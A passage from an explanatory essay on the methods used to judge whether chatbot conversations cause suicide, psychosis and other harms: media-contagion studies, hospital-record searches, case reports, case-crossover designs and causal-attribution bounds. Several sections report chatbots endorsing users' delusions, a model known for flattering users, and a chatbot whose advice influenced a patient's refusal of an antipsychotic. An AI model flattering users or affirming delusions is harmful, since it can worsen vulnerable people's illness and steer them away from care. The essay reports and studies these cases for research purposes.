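| The chatbot raises the risk by 20% among people at ten times the average risk | 430,000 |
| The chatbot doubles the average risk | 235,000 |

A trial without any deaths is not very reassuring either, because if none of n people has an outcome, the true risk could still be as high as about 3/n (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). For 1,000 people followed for a year, that upper limit is 300 suicides per 100,000, or 30 times the normal rate in this example.

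OpenAI has enough users to randomly assign two groups of 4.3 million people to different versions of a model, since together the groups would make up less than 1% of ChatGPT's weekly users. But this would compare the two versions, not people who use ChatGPT with people who don't, and OpenAI would need to know which users had died. It also couldn't ethically keep offering people a version that it suspected of contributing to suicides.

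### Front-page suicides

Media researchers had the same difficulty with news reports of suicide, and they partly solved it by studying whole countries. In *The Influence of Suggestion on Suicide* (1974), the sociologist David Phillips listed 33 suicides that had made the front page of *The New York Times* between 1947 and 1968. He compared the number of US suicides just after each story with the average for the same month in the years before and after. The number was above that average after 26 of the 33 stories. If the stories had no effect, 26 or more increases would occur by chance only about once in 1,500 times.

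Comparing the same month in neighbouring years removes the effects of seasons and steady trends, but not of other events in that month. As further evidence of imitation, Phillips found that the increases were larger after stories that stayed on the front page longer, and that they occurred mainly where newspapers had published the story. He called this imitation the Werther effect, after the hero of Goethe's 1774 novel, which people at the time blamed for a series of suicides.

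*Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues, 2020) combined the better studies from the following decades. In 14 studies of celebrity suicides, deaths by suicide rose by 13% in the weeks after the news (95% confidence interval 8% to 18%). In a country with 4,000 suicides a month, that would be 520 more deaths, while chance alone typically changes the monthly total by about 63.

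When reports named the method, deaths by that method rose by 30%. This supports the idea that people imitated the celebrity, because a recession or a bad winter would be unlikely to increase deaths by that method in particular. The Brazilian babies named after soap opera characters are the same kind of evidence.

The 13% may still be too high. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues found signs of publication bias, which arises when researchers or journals are less likely to publish studies that find no effect. The results also varied a lot between studies.

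For reports about suicide in general, each additional article was associated with a 0.2% rise in suicides, which could easily be chance. Heavy coverage could still have an effect, because the upper end of the range was 0.8% per article, or about 8% for ten more articles.

Counting studies gives a less consistent picture than combining their estimates. It treats a study too small to detect a 13% increase as evidence against one. The sociologist Steven Stack found an increase in suicides in only 36% of 55 studies in an earlier review, but Domaradzki (2021) reviewed 108 papers in *The Werther Effect, the Papageno Effect or No Effect?* and concluded that the vast majority supported a causal effect.

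The method works because news of a celebrity's death reaches millions of people on the same day. Conversations with chatbots take place every day. If they caused 520 deaths in a country over a year, there would be about 10 extra deaths each week and no sudden increase for researchers to find.

### The dispute over *13 Reasons Why*

Netflix released the first season of *13 Reasons Why*, a drama about a teenage girl who dies by suicide, on 31 March 2017. In 2019, Jeffrey Bridge and others estimated that 195 more Americans aged 10 to 17 died by suicide between April and December that year than expected from earlier trends. The increase was limited to boys, although the researchers had expected the series to affect girls more.

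The estimate depends on the forecast. In *Reanalysis of the Bridge et al. study of suicide* (2020), the communication researcher Daniel Romer pointed out that suicide rates among American teenagers had been rising since 2008 and that the rate among young men aged 15 to 19 rose by 20% from 2016 to 2017. Bridge et al. had forecast a nearly flat rate for 2017, so they attributed the general rise to the series.

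Romer allowed for a curved trend and still found an increase among boys in April. But he found an equally large one in March, before the series came out, and no significant increase over the three months from April to June. Among girls, the April estimate was positive, but its range included zero.

Bridge, Greenhouse and colleagues (2020) replied in *Formal Comment* that their models had accounted for trend and season, and that Romer had reproduced their April result. They attributed the March increase to the trailers Netflix was showing to young people throughout that month. They added that a boy in the series also attempts suicide, and that another research team had found increases in both sexes up to age 19.

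In *Reanalysis of the effects of “13 Reasons Why”* (2020), Romer replied that the series seemed to attract little attention in March. Google searches about suicide did not rise noticeably until a few days after the release, and Twitter discussion of the series increased sharply in April. He also objected that Bridge's forecasting method could follow only a straight-line trend, while suicides among boys had been rising at an increasing rate.

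Romer has the stronger case on boys. The trailers could explain the March increase only if they had about as much effect as the whole series, and there is no independent evidence that they did. But his analysis doesn't show that the series was harmless, because monthly totals can't separate a rise in late March from one in early April. Romer recommends using weekly figures.

The number of publications about the series also makes the evidence look larger than it is. *Towards the Influence of Media on Suicidality*, a systematic review, notes that there are few original studies, which many other articles cite repeatedly.

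A study of suicides before and after ChatGPT's launch would face the same dispute about the forecast. The dispute would be harder to resolve because people took up chatbots over several years rather than in a single month.

### Stories of coping

Some stories may prevent suicides. Researchers call this the Papageno effect, after a character in Mozart's *The Magic Flute* who gives up his plan to die when three boys remind him of an alternative. In some randomised trials, stories of hope and recovery have reduced suicidal thoughts and made people more willing to seek help.

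In 2017 the American rapper Logic released "1-800-273-8255", a song about a caller in crisis who finds help. The title was then the number of the national suicide prevention line. For the 34 days when the song received the most attention, Niederkrotenthaler and others compared the numbers of calls and suicides with those expected from longer trends. The line received 9,915 more calls than expected, an increase of 6.9%. There were 245 fewer suicides than expected (95% confidence interval 36 to 453), a decrease of 5.5%.

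*Association of the Song “1-800-273-8255” with Lifeline Calls and Suicides*, a summary by the Suicide Prevention Resource Center, describes the study as well designed but unable to establish causality. The rise in calls makes a protective effect more plausible. But if the song saved lives only through calls, about one in every 40 additional calls must have prevented a death to reach the estimate of 245 deaths prevented, or one in 275 to reach the lower end of the range. Either the song also helped people who never called, or 245 is too high.

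A story can also help some people and harm others. Romer and others surveyed viewers of the second season of *13 Reasons Why* and found that some vulnerable people who watched all of it were less suicidal afterwards than people who had not watched. Vulnerable people who stopped partway were worse off, though they may have stopped because they already felt worse. If both effects were real, a national total would show only their net effect. The same would be true for chatbots.

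### Two searches of hospital records

Hospital records can identify individual people who appear to have come to harm. Two research groups have searched the notes that staff wrote about psychiatric patients:

| | Central Denmark Region | Vanderbilt University Medical Center, Tennessee |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the records | 53,974 | 215,712 |
| Period | September 2022 to June 2025 | December 2022 to April 2026 |
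| Patients with relevant notes | 126 | 73, all with a psychotic disorder |
| Apparent cases of harm | 38 | 28 |
| Cases as a share of all patients | 0.07% | 0.013% |

For the Danish study, *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use among patients*, Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard searched 10.7 million notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings that ChatGPT had suggested. Olsen and Reinecke-Tellefsen each read the 181 matching notes and decided whether chatbot use had potentially contributed to a patient's symptoms. They resolved any disagreements through discussion.

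Among the 38 patients, the main problem was delusions in 11, suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six, and an eating disorder in five. The rest had problems such as mania, compulsions or anxiety. The criteria were broad enough to include, for example, a patient whose delusion was about a chatbot, even if the patient might otherwise have had a similar delusion about television.

Olsen and colleagues also found 32 patients whose notes described seemingly constructive uses of chatbots, such as understanding their illness, talking through problems or feeling less lonely. Another 20 had used them for practical tasks. We can't tell from these counts how many patients benefited, or from the 38 how many the chatbots harmed. Staff are also more likely to write down that a chatbot encouraged a delusion than that it explained a diagnosis well.

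Dividing 38 by 53,974 does not give a rate of harm. Staff did not routinely ask patients about chatbots, and the search missed notes that named only a chatbot outside its search terms. Some of the 38 might have become just as ill without a chatbot. Nobody knows how many of the 53,974 patients used a chatbot, so even a correct count of harmed patients would have the wrong denominator.

According to Aarhus University's *New research*, the study does not document a direct causal relationship, but some readers treated its figures as a measure of harm. Reiter (2026), in *AI in Healthcare*, writes that the researchers found 38 cases in which chatbot use "caused harm", involving fewer than 0.1% of patients. *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), an OECD entry in an incident database, describes chatbot use as having "directly led" to worse mental health.

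In the same statement, Østergaard calls the 38 cases "the tip of the iceberg" because many others probably never reached the records. Staff probably did miss cases, but the number of people harmed could still be lower than 38 if chatbots made no difference to most of the patients counted. He also attributes part of the rise in such notes to greater awareness among staff.

### First episodes at Vanderbilt

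Vanderbilt researchers Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) looked only for "AI psychosis", a media label, not a diagnosis. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, they searched notes for AI-related words and kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder. Two of the researchers sorted the patients into three groups, and a third settled disagreements. They judged that chatbot use had worsened the psychosis in 28 cases. Another 17 patients had used AI for something unrelated, such as finding recipes, and 28 had delusions involving AI but no recorded chatbot use.

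Of the 28 patients whose psychosis a chatbot had apparently worsened, 17 (60.7%) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with three of the 17 whose chatbot use was unrelated to their psychosis and eight of the 28 who only had delusions about AI. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people may be especially vulnerable early in the illness.

The way doctors take notes could produce the same difference. When someone becomes psychotic for the first time, doctors and relatives look for a cause, so they are more likely to ask about chatbots and connect them with the symptoms. A patient who has had schizophrenia for ten years may use a chatbot just as heavily without anyone writing it down. Doctors would have to ask every patient the same questions to separate the two explanations.

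Patients can also have a psychiatric history before their first psychotic episode. Of the 28 patients, 25 had taken psychiatric medication and 16 had already spent time in a psychiatric hospital. The researchers classified the cases using a scheme proposed by Matthew Flathers, Spencer Roux and John Torous and described in Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026). They judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 patients and had become the subject of the delusion in six. It appeared to have set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three cases.

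Like the Danish figure, the 0.013% is not a rate of harm. It leaves out patients whose doctors did not ask and people who never sought treatment, and its denominator includes patients who never used a chatbot. Bergson and colleagues write that it "converges with" OpenAI's estimates of how many users and messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. But the similarity means almost nothing, because the Vanderbilt figure is a share of patients over more than three years, while OpenAI's are shares of users in one week and of messages.

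The study also found that 24 of the 28 cases came after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model known for flattering its users. But the months after the release make up 57% of the period searched, many more people were using chatbots by then, and doctors had begun to hear about AI psychosis. The researchers acknowledge that their design can't show whether the model was responsible.

### What case reports add

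A case report can describe one patient in much more detail than a search of records can. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who talked at length with ChatGPT after taking psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. He slept about five hours in six nights and believed he was having a spiritual awakening. The chatbot gave him some sensible advice, such as not to leave his job without a plan, but it also told him, "Your brain isn't fried. It's finally unboxed."

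Shah and Morrin consider the drugs the more likely cause of his psychosis. It is easier to connect a conversation to one decision than to a whole illness, and they have better evidence that the chatbot influenced his treatment. In the emergency department he refused an antipsychotic and said that a chatbot's advice had influenced him, and the log contains that advice. He might have refused anyway, as many people with mania do, and he accepted the drug once he was on a ward.

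In August 2026, Danish psychiatrists described a case that is harder to explain without the chatbot. A man in his twenties developed mania and delusions of grandeur during weeks of intense ChatGPT use. He had no personal or family history of mental illness and did not take drugs. In his log, the chatbot repeatedly endorsed his delusions, and both he and his psychiatrists believe that it contributed to his illness. But he was also under severe stress, with both parents newly diagnosed with serious illnesses, and first episodes of mania often occur at about his age. The psychiatrists acknowledge that they don't know what would have happened without ChatGPT.

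A long chat log can distract from a physical illness. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) reports on a 13-year-old girl whose parents found thousands of messages in which a chatbot had suggested that she had supernatural powers. When she reached hospital, she also had a fever and confusion, after a week of cold symptoms and sleeplessness. Infection or inflammation of the brain can cause the same symptoms, so her doctors arranged extensive physical tests.

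Case reports can show that a chatbot endorsed a delusion and suggest how it might have made the delusion stronger. They can't show how often this happens, because psychiatrists write up cases in which the chatbot seems important. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, adds that some patients tell their doctors they use a chatbot but don't say what they have told it.

There is also little other research to compare them with. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) found 119 articles on the subject, of which only seven dealt mainly with AI psychosis. Another 32 were general discussions without new data.

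### People as their own comparison

Neither case reports nor the Vanderbilt records include similar people who stayed well. A case-crossover study doesn't need them, because it compares each patient with themselves at an earlier time. Researchers start with people who have had a crisis, such as an emergency admission for psychosis, and compare each person's exposure just before the crisis with their exposure during an earlier period of the same length.

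Suppose researchers have usage records for 200 people admitted in a crisis, and compare the week before admission with a week two months earlier:

| | Heavy use in the earlier week | No heavy use in the earlier week |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy use in the week before the crisis | 40 | 60 |
| No heavy use in the week before the crisis | 30 | 70 |

The 40 people who used a chatbot heavily in both weeks and the 70 who did so in neither provide no comparison, because their exposure did not change. The other 90 used one heavily in only one of the two weeks. If heavy use had no effect, the crisis would be equally likely to follow either week, and the 90 would split about evenly. Instead, 60 had their heavy week just before the crisis and 30 had it earlier:

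odds ratio = 60 / 30 = 2

The 95% range is about 1.3 to 3.1. If nothing else differed between the two weeks, heavy use would have roughly doubled the risk of a crisis in the following days.

The design needs far fewer people than a trial because everyone in it has had the outcome. To detect a 20% increase in risk, researchers would need about 950 people whose use differed between the two weeks. With the proportions in the table, finding them would require about 2,100 crises, while a trial would need 8.6 million participants.

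Like the within-person models in panel studies, this design removes confounding by lasting differences between people but not by factors that change over time. *Pharmacoepidemiology unpacked*, a guide to research on drug safety, recommends such designs for brief exposures and sudden outcomes.

This calculation works poorly for some of the harms people worry about most. According to *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a minority of users seem to drift into delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks. A person who has talked to a chatbot for five hours a day since the spring would be among the 40 who used one heavily in both weeks, so the calculation would exclude them.

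A related design, the self-controlled case series, uses a person's whole record instead of two windows. Suppose 100 people each had one emergency admission in a year and each used a chatbot heavily for five weeks of that year. If heavy use made no difference, about 10 of the admissions would fall in those weeks. If 20 did, the admission rate would be (20 / 5) / (80 / 47) = 2.35 times as high in weeks of heavy use as in other weeks.

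This calculation assumes that a crisis doesn't change people's later use. Shah and Morrin's patient agreed to stay off ChatGPT as part of his care. In a case series, the weeks after his admission would count as time with no chatbot use and no new crisis, which would make the chatbot look more dangerous than it was. The standard version of the design can't be used for suicide, because death ends both the person's chatbot use and the record.

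### When distress comes first

The odds ratio of 2 could also arise if chatbots had no effect. Suppose that 30 of the 200 people would have used a chatbot heavily only in the week before the crisis and 30 only in the earlier week. Another 30, who would not otherwise have used one heavily in either week, begin to sleep badly and feel frightened in the days before the crisis, so they talk to a chatbot for hours. The researchers would again count 60 people against 30, but the early stages of the crisis would have caused the difference.

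In epidemiology, protopathic bias occurs when early symptoms of an illness lead someone to take a drug that then appears to cause it. Studies of chatbot conversations can have the same problem, because distress can lead a person to talk to a chatbot. It is less of a problem in research on the weather, because a person's distress can't change the temperature. *Independent and interactive effects of wet bulb globe temperature and air pollution* applies a case-crossover design to suicides in Utah. For a death on a Sunday in April 2016, the comparison days were all the other Sundays in that month.

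The Utah researchers could also use days after the death for comparison, because the weather would have been the same if the person had lived. Researchers studying chatbots can use only earlier days. This creates another difficulty because, as more people take up chatbots, use will tend to be higher in the later week whether or not it does any harm.

*Association between venlafaxine use and the risk of withdrawal from nonopioid substances*, a study of an antidepressant, shows two ways to deal with these problems. The researchers excluded the seven days before each event, so that medicines people took in response to early symptoms would not count. They also matched each patient with a "future case", a person of the same age and sex who had the same kind of event 60 to 180 days later, and compared what the two people took on the same dates.

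In the chatbot example, suppose that 45 future cases used a chatbot heavily only in the later week and 30 only in the earlier one. Their odds ratio is 45 / 30 = 1.5, although none of them was about to have a crisis. Dividing the original figure by this one removes the general trend:

2 / 1.5 = 1.33

The 95% range is now about 0.7 to 2.5, so the data would be compatible with no effect. Future cases can also correct for a slowly developing illness if they are already in its early stages, but not for distress that begins three days before a crisis, because their own distress has not started yet.

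Leaving a gap is a better test for sudden distress. If the odds ratio falls from 2 to 1 when researchers ignore the last week, the heavy use was probably a response to the approaching crisis, or else the chatbot's effect was very quick, and this test can't distinguish between the two. If the ratio stays at 2, sudden distress is less likely to explain it, though distress that began a month earlier still could.

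Researchers could also calculate the odds ratio for an activity that distress would increase but that is unlikely to cause a crisis, such as playing music at four in the morning. If that odds ratio is also 2, sleeplessness probably explains both associations. Researchers may be able to tell from dated chat logs whether the symptoms or the heavy use came first.

The most informative comparison would be between similar people who received different replies. If a crisis was just as likely after replies that challenged a delusion as after replies that endorsed it, the content of the replies probably made little difference.

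### Reporting adverse events

Drug regulators collect reports of suspected side effects from doctors, patients and manufacturers. Anyone who suspects a drug can report it without proving that it caused the problem. Analysts then look for unusual patterns in the reports.

News coverage has partly filled this role for chatbots, but it is a poor substitute. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026) reviewed 71 news articles about 36 alleged cases of harm. Of the 61 articles with complete severity information, 35 concerned a suicide. This does not mean that most harm from chatbots is fatal, because the figure counts articles rather than people, and deaths attract more coverage than less severe harm. About 56% of the articles relied mainly on chat logs or screenshots, and only one relied on police or medical documents.

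*Digital Adverse Events* proposes a formal reporting system. It defines a digital adverse event as an unintended negative outcome that occurs after someone uses a digital system, whether or not the digital system caused it. These outcomes can include psychosis, emotional dependence and withdrawal from other people. The reporting system would classify each report by the type of problem, how it might have come about, how severe it was, what made the user vulnerable and how the digital system was designed.

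Such reports can reveal a kind of harm that nobody thought to study. They can also point to a particular product or update. Suppose a registry has 400 reports about chatbot A, 40 of which mention delusions, and 4,000 about other chatbots, 100 of which do. Drug safety analysts would compare them with a reporting odds ratio:

(40 / 360) / (100 / 3,900) = 4.3

Delusions make up a much larger share of the complaints about chatbot A. Researchers can calculate the ratio without knowing the number of users, but it is not a relative risk. If a newspaper story about chatbot A had prompted 20 of the 40 reports of delusions, the ratio without them would be (20 / 360) / (100 / 3,900) = 2.2, although users' health would be the same. The ratio would also be high if chatbot A attracted people who were already prone to delusions, or if it caused unusually few other complaints.

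A registry can't provide a rate of harm either, since most people never report what happened to them. Ruth's doctor would report her pneumonia only if Ruth mentioned the chatbot and the doctor thought its advice mattered. If reports about a chatbot doubled in a month, the cause could be a dangerous update, a new group of users or a well-publicised lawsuit.

These explanations would be easier to tell apart in individual cases if reports included the product and model version, the dates of use and of the first symptoms, and any drugs, illness or loss of sleep. The chat log, included with the patient's consent, would also help.

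Bergson and colleagues recommend that psychiatrists routinely ask patients about AI. If a hospital asked everyone it admitted, researchers could compare chatbot use among patients with psychosis and patients with other conditions. Whether a patient was asked would no longer depend on whether the doctor had heard of AI psychosis, though the patient's distress might still have begun before the chatbot use.

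A registry limited to adverse events would also leave out patients whom a chatbot had persuaded to seek help. Hospitals could record those cases by asking each patient whether a chatbot had encouraged or discouraged their visit.

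## The probability that one conversation caused one outcome

A hospital that asks every patient about chatbots can learn how often people used one before they fell ill, but it can't tell any of them whether their own conversation caused the illness. Usually the most anyone can give a single patient is a probability, or a range that contains it.

In the notation of potential outcomes, the probability of necessity (PN) is

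PN = P(Y(0) = 0 | X = 1, Y = 1)

The bar means "given that". PN is the probability that Ruth would have stayed out of hospital if she had not asked the chatbot (Y(0) = 0), given that she did ask (X = 1) and went into hospital (Y = 1).

### What a relative risk implies

Suppose researchers decide at random which people with a cough ask a chatbot, and 3% of those who ask go into hospital, compared with 2% of those who don't. The relative risk is 1.5. Of every 1,000 people who ask, 30 go into hospital, and 20 would have gone without the chatbot. If the chatbot never keeps anyone out of hospital, those 20 are all among the 30. The other 10 are there because of the conversation, so the probability that the conversation caused a given one of the 30 admissions is one third.

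If p₁ is the risk with the exposure and p₀ the risk without it, the same calculation is

PN = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁ = 1 − p₀ / p₁ = 1 − 1 / relative risk

Epidemiologists call this quantity the excess fraction. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, prove that it equals the probability of necessity under two conditions:

- There is no confounding.
- The exposure protects no one from the outcome.

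Random assignment takes care of the first condition but not the second. If the chatbot also keeps some people out of hospital, the 20 who would have gone without it may include people who asked and stayed well. In the extreme case it saved all 20 and put all 30 of the others in hospital. One third is then only the lower bound, and the upper bound is 1. In general, without confounding,

max(0, p₁ − p₀) / p₁ ≤ PN ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀) / p₁

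The upper bound falls below 100% only when the two risks add up to more than 100%, so it can be informative for common outcomes but not for rare harms. In the British trial of personal advice, 75.6% of people who had discussed a problem with the chatbot reported following its advice, compared with 59.5% of those who had chatted about hobbies. For someone in the first group who reported following the advice, the probability that they would not have done so after a chat about hobbies is between 21% and 54%.

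The lower bound can also support a claim of benefit. In the Chinese vaccine trial, 7.1% of parents with access to the chatbot had their daughter vaccinated or booked an appointment, compared with 1.8% of the control group. For a parent with access who did either, the probability that they would not have done so without the chatbot is at least 1 − 1.8 / 7.1, or about 75%, ignoring chance and the effects of dropout. This bound holds even if the chatbot discouraged some other parents.

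### Adding data on ordinary use

Outside a trial, people choose whether to ask a chatbot, and their choice carries information about them. Tian and Pearl use it by combining a trial with data on ordinary use:

[P(Y = 1) − P(Y(0) = 1)] / P(X = 1, Y = 1) ≤ PN ≤ [P(Y(0) = 0) − P(X = 0, Y = 0)] / P(X = 1, Y = 1)

A lower bound below 0 counts as 0, and an upper bound above 1 counts as 1. The symbols mean:

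- P(Y = 1) is the share of all people who have the outcome when everyone chooses for themselves.
- P(Y(0) = 1) and P(Y(0) = 0) are the shares who would and would not have it if nobody were exposed. The control group of a trial provides these.
- P(X = 1, Y = 1) is the share of all people who choose the exposure and have the outcome.
- P(X = 0, Y = 0) is the share who do neither.

Suppose that 4,000 of 10,000 people with a cough ask a chatbot, and that 120 of them go into hospital, as do 120 of the 6,000 who don't ask. The risks are again 3% and 2%, and the excess fraction is one third. Now suppose a trial in the same population finds that 1.8% go into hospital when nobody has a chatbot, or 180 of the 10,000. The non-users account for 120 of those, so only 60 of the users would have gone into hospital anyway. At least half of the 120 users who did go therefore went because of the chatbot. The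 excess fraction was too low because the users were healthier to begin with. If the trial had found 2.4% instead, the lower bound on that share would be zero.

Tian and Pearl's example concerns a lawsuit over a painkiller. In their invented trial, 16 of every 1,000 people given the drug die, compared with 14 of every 1,000 without it, so the excess fraction is 12.5%. Among people who choose for themselves, 2 of 1,000 users and 28 of 1,000 non-users die. If none of these 2,000 people had taken the drug, the trial's death rate implies that 28 would have died. The non-users already account for all 28, so neither of the two users who died would have died without the drug, and the probability of necessity is 100%.

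They acknowledge that they contrived these numbers, and the result is sensitive to small changes in them. If 15 people per 1,000 had died without the drug in the trial, instead of 14, the lower bound would drop from 100% to zero. In a trial with 1,000 people in each group, the measured death rate would typically differ from the true rate by nearly 4 per 1,000.

Combining trial data with observational data is more useful when outcomes are common. *Probabilities of Causation* (Li and Pearl, 2022) gives a simulated example in which a trial alone shows that between 5% and 52% of the population would catch a virus without a vaccine but stay well with it. Adding data on people who chose for themselves whether to get vaccinated narrows the range to between 33% and 41%. For chatbots, the trial's control group would have to go without any chatbot and resemble the people in the usage data, and few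 existing trials meet both requirements.

### Harm behind an average of zero

Suppose that conversations with a chatbot cause crises in 10 of 1,000 people and prevent them in 10 others, while 20 people have a crisis either way. The risk is 3% with the chatbot and 3% without it, so the average effect and the excess fraction are both zero. But 10 of the 30 users who had a crisis would have avoided it without the chatbot, so the probability of necessity is one third.

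As with populations A and B, a trial's results would be the same whether the chatbot had harmed nobody or had harmed 30 people and saved 30. *What's the Harm?* (2022) defines the "fraction negatively affected" as the share of people whom a change makes worse off, and shows that even experiments can only bound it. Here it lies between 0 and 3%. Even if each recognisable group gets the option that is better for it on average, some people in that group may still be made worse off. The paper also bounds this remaining harm.

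Statisticians disagree about what should count as detecting harm. *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024) distinguishes between interventionist and counterfactual analyses. In the first, researchers look for a recognisable group with more expected deaths under treatment. In the second, they look for proof that the treatment kills anyone at all. With trial data alone, the two are the same test, because the lower bound on the share harmed rises above zero only if some recorded group does worse on average under treatment. Neither analysis would therefore reveal the ten crises if harm and benefit were spread evenly across every group.

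Harm and benefit may also come through different routes. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) divides the fraction of people harmed according to causal pathway, using the example of a cancer treatment that improves survival but has severe side effects. Similarly, a chatbot might give a user good advice but also keep them awake until 4 a.m., a harm that better advice wouldn't reduce.

### Outcomes that come sooner

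The excess fraction misses people whose outcome the exposure only brought forward. Greenland and Robins (1988), in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, imagine a group of soldiers exposed to radiation from a nuclear test. Within 20 years, 24 of them develop leukaemia, and 18 of those would have developed it in that time without the radiation. The excess fraction is 6 / 24, or 25%, even if the radiation brought forward some of the other 18 cases.

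One explanation is that the radiation caused mutations in six soldiers and had no effect on the rest. Another is that it made leukaemia appear five years sooner in everyone who was going to get it. In that case, the last six to fall ill would still have been healthy at 20 years without the radiation, so the excess is the same, but the radiation contributed to all 24 cases. Greenland and Robins call the share of cases to which an exposure contributed the etiologic fraction. It is 25% under the first explanation and 100% under the second. A larger study wouldn't help to choose between them, because that requires biological knowledge of how the exposure works.

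Their objection applies to the suggestion that chatbots might make a coming psychosis start earlier, because the probability of necessity then depends on the date by which the psychosis must have started. If a man would have become psychotic in December anyway and a chatbot brought this forward to March, the probability is 1 for psychosis by the end of March and 0 for psychosis by the end of the year.

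Calculating the fraction from rates instead of risks doesn't solve the problem. Suppose that heavy chatbot use halved every patient's time to relapse, from an average of twelve months to six, and that relapses occurred at a constant rate. By the end of a year, 86% of heavy users would have relapsed, compared with 63% without the chatbot, so the excess fraction would be 27%. The monthly rate of relapse would double, so the fraction based on rates would be 50%. Yet the chatbot would have hastened every relapse. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* calls it a common fallacy to treat the fraction based on rates as the probability of causation. Where timing matters, Greenland and Robins suggest estimating the time lost, which here averages six months per patient.

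### What knowledge of the person adds

Bounds on the probability of necessity narrow when researchers know which groups of people an exposure harms. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, an exposure lowers the average risk from 45% to 25%, yet the probability of necessity is at least 60%. The exposure raises the risk from 10% to 40% for half of the people and lowers it from 80% to 10% for the other half. Of 100 exposed people, 20 in the first group and five in the second have the outcome. Without the exposure, only five people in the first group would have had it, so at least 15 of the 25 have it because of the exposure. For someone with the outcome who is known to be in the first group, the probability is at least 15 / 20, or 75%.

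The same reasoning can show that a claim of benefit is too large. Mueller, Li and Pearl (2021), in *Causes of Effects*, describe a drug maker whose figures show that 314 of 464 patients who chose its drug recovered (68%), compared with 127 of 236 who did not (54%). By the excess fraction, the drug caused about a fifth of the recoveries among those who took it. But men recovered far more often than women, with or without the drug, and were also more likely to choose it. Only 2 of the 116 men who did not take the drug failed to recover, so only about six of the 354 men who took it would have failed to recover without it. Only one woman who took it recovered. If sex is the only confounder, the drug caused at most about seven of the 314 recoveries. A company that compares its chatbot's users with non-users could overstate the chatbot's benefit in the same way.

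A person's probability can lie outside the range for the whole population. In another example, a vaccine saves between 10% and 50% of people overall, but the range is 55% to 75% for people of one ancestry and 0% to 25% for everyone else.

These calculations can use only traits that the exposure did not affect. They can include Ruth's age, her fever and what she typed before the reply, but not what she wrote afterwards, because the reply may have influenced it. Mueller and colleagues give separate formulas for intermediate steps. If the chatbot's reply could put someone in hospital only by delaying a visit to a doctor, it can have harmed only people whose visit it delayed. In one of their examples, information about such a step lowers an upper bound from 50% to 10%.

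Several recent papers relax the requirements of these methods:

- Researchers rarely have one study that records everything. Xie and Li (2026), in *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams*, combine studies that each record a different trait, such as age in one and severity of symptoms in another.
- A chatbot can recommend rest, an appointment or an ambulance, which is more than the two options the basic formulas allow. Shu and Li (2026), in *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation*, prove a single formula for any number of options and outcomes.
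- Loneliness and mood vary by degree. *Probabilities of Causation for Continuous Outcomes* (2026) extends the probability of necessity to such scores. The bounds narrow considerably if people who would do well with the exposure also tend to do well without it.

Zhang and colleagues also provide confidence intervals that allow for the exposure protecting some people. These intervals require that few people belong to groups in which the exposure has almost no effect. That condition is doubtful for chatbots, because most conversations probably don't change anyone's health.

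*Sharp bounds for posterior causal attribution given complete factual records* (2026) comes closest to the situation of an investigator with a long chat log. It bounds the effect of an exposure given everything recorded about a case, including events after the exposure. But its model has no hidden common causes, so anything that affects two recorded events must also be recorded. If Ruth's sister phoned on Sunday and told her not to fuss, the call could have influenced both Ruth's next message and her decision to stay at home, but the log would not contain it.

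### One conversation among hundreds

Suppose Ruth asked again on Monday and the chatbot again recommended rest. Her log would be the same under either of these assumptions:

| | She would have seen a doctor if either reply had urged it | Either reassuring reply was enough to keep her at home |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome with a different reply on Sunday only | Out of hospital | In hospital |
| Outcome with a different reply on Monday only | Out of hospital | In hospital |
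| Outcome with different replies on both days | Out of hospital | Out of hospital |
| Sum of the two replies' probabilities of necessity | 200% | 0% |

In the first column, each reply was necessary, so each gets full credit for the same admission. In the second, the two replies together put her in hospital, but neither passes the but-for test, which is met only if the outcome would not have happened without the cause.

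Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, explain such cases with sufficient causes, which are sets of conditions (component causes) that together produce an outcome. A delusional crisis might require a vulnerable person, three sleepless nights and a chatbot that agrees with that person. The crisis would not happen if any of the three were missing, so each would account for 100% of it and their shares would add up to 300%. Greenland and Robins note that, for the same reason, the shares of lung cancer due to asbestos and to smoking add up to more than 100% among people exposed to both.

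The apparent strength of a component cause depends on how common the other component causes are. If everyone slept well, a chatbot giving the same replies would trigger fewer crises, and its relative risk would fall. A probability of necessity estimated among psychiatric patients therefore can't be applied to users in general.

*Assessing Interactive Causes of an Occurred Outcome Due to Two Binary Exposures* (2026) estimates the probability that two exposures interacted to produce an outcome, using a second outcome measured in the same people. In *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) divide responsibility according to how a person would have responded to each combination of exposures. Nobody can observe all of those responses in one person, so they average over the possible patterns of response. Any such division needs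 a rule for cases where both causes were necessary. Greenland and Robins regard choosing that rule as a legal question, because both causes were equally indispensable.

Neither method extends easily to a long chat history. If each conversation either happens or doesn't, two conversations have four possible combinations, of which we observe one. Ten have 1,024, and a hundred have about 10³⁰. Conversations also lead to one another, so removing the first might remove the next fifty. Treating a whole month of use as the exposure is more manageable. The but-for test then works again in Ruth's second column, but the answer applies to the month as a whole rather than to any single conversation.

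### How drug safety experts score a single case

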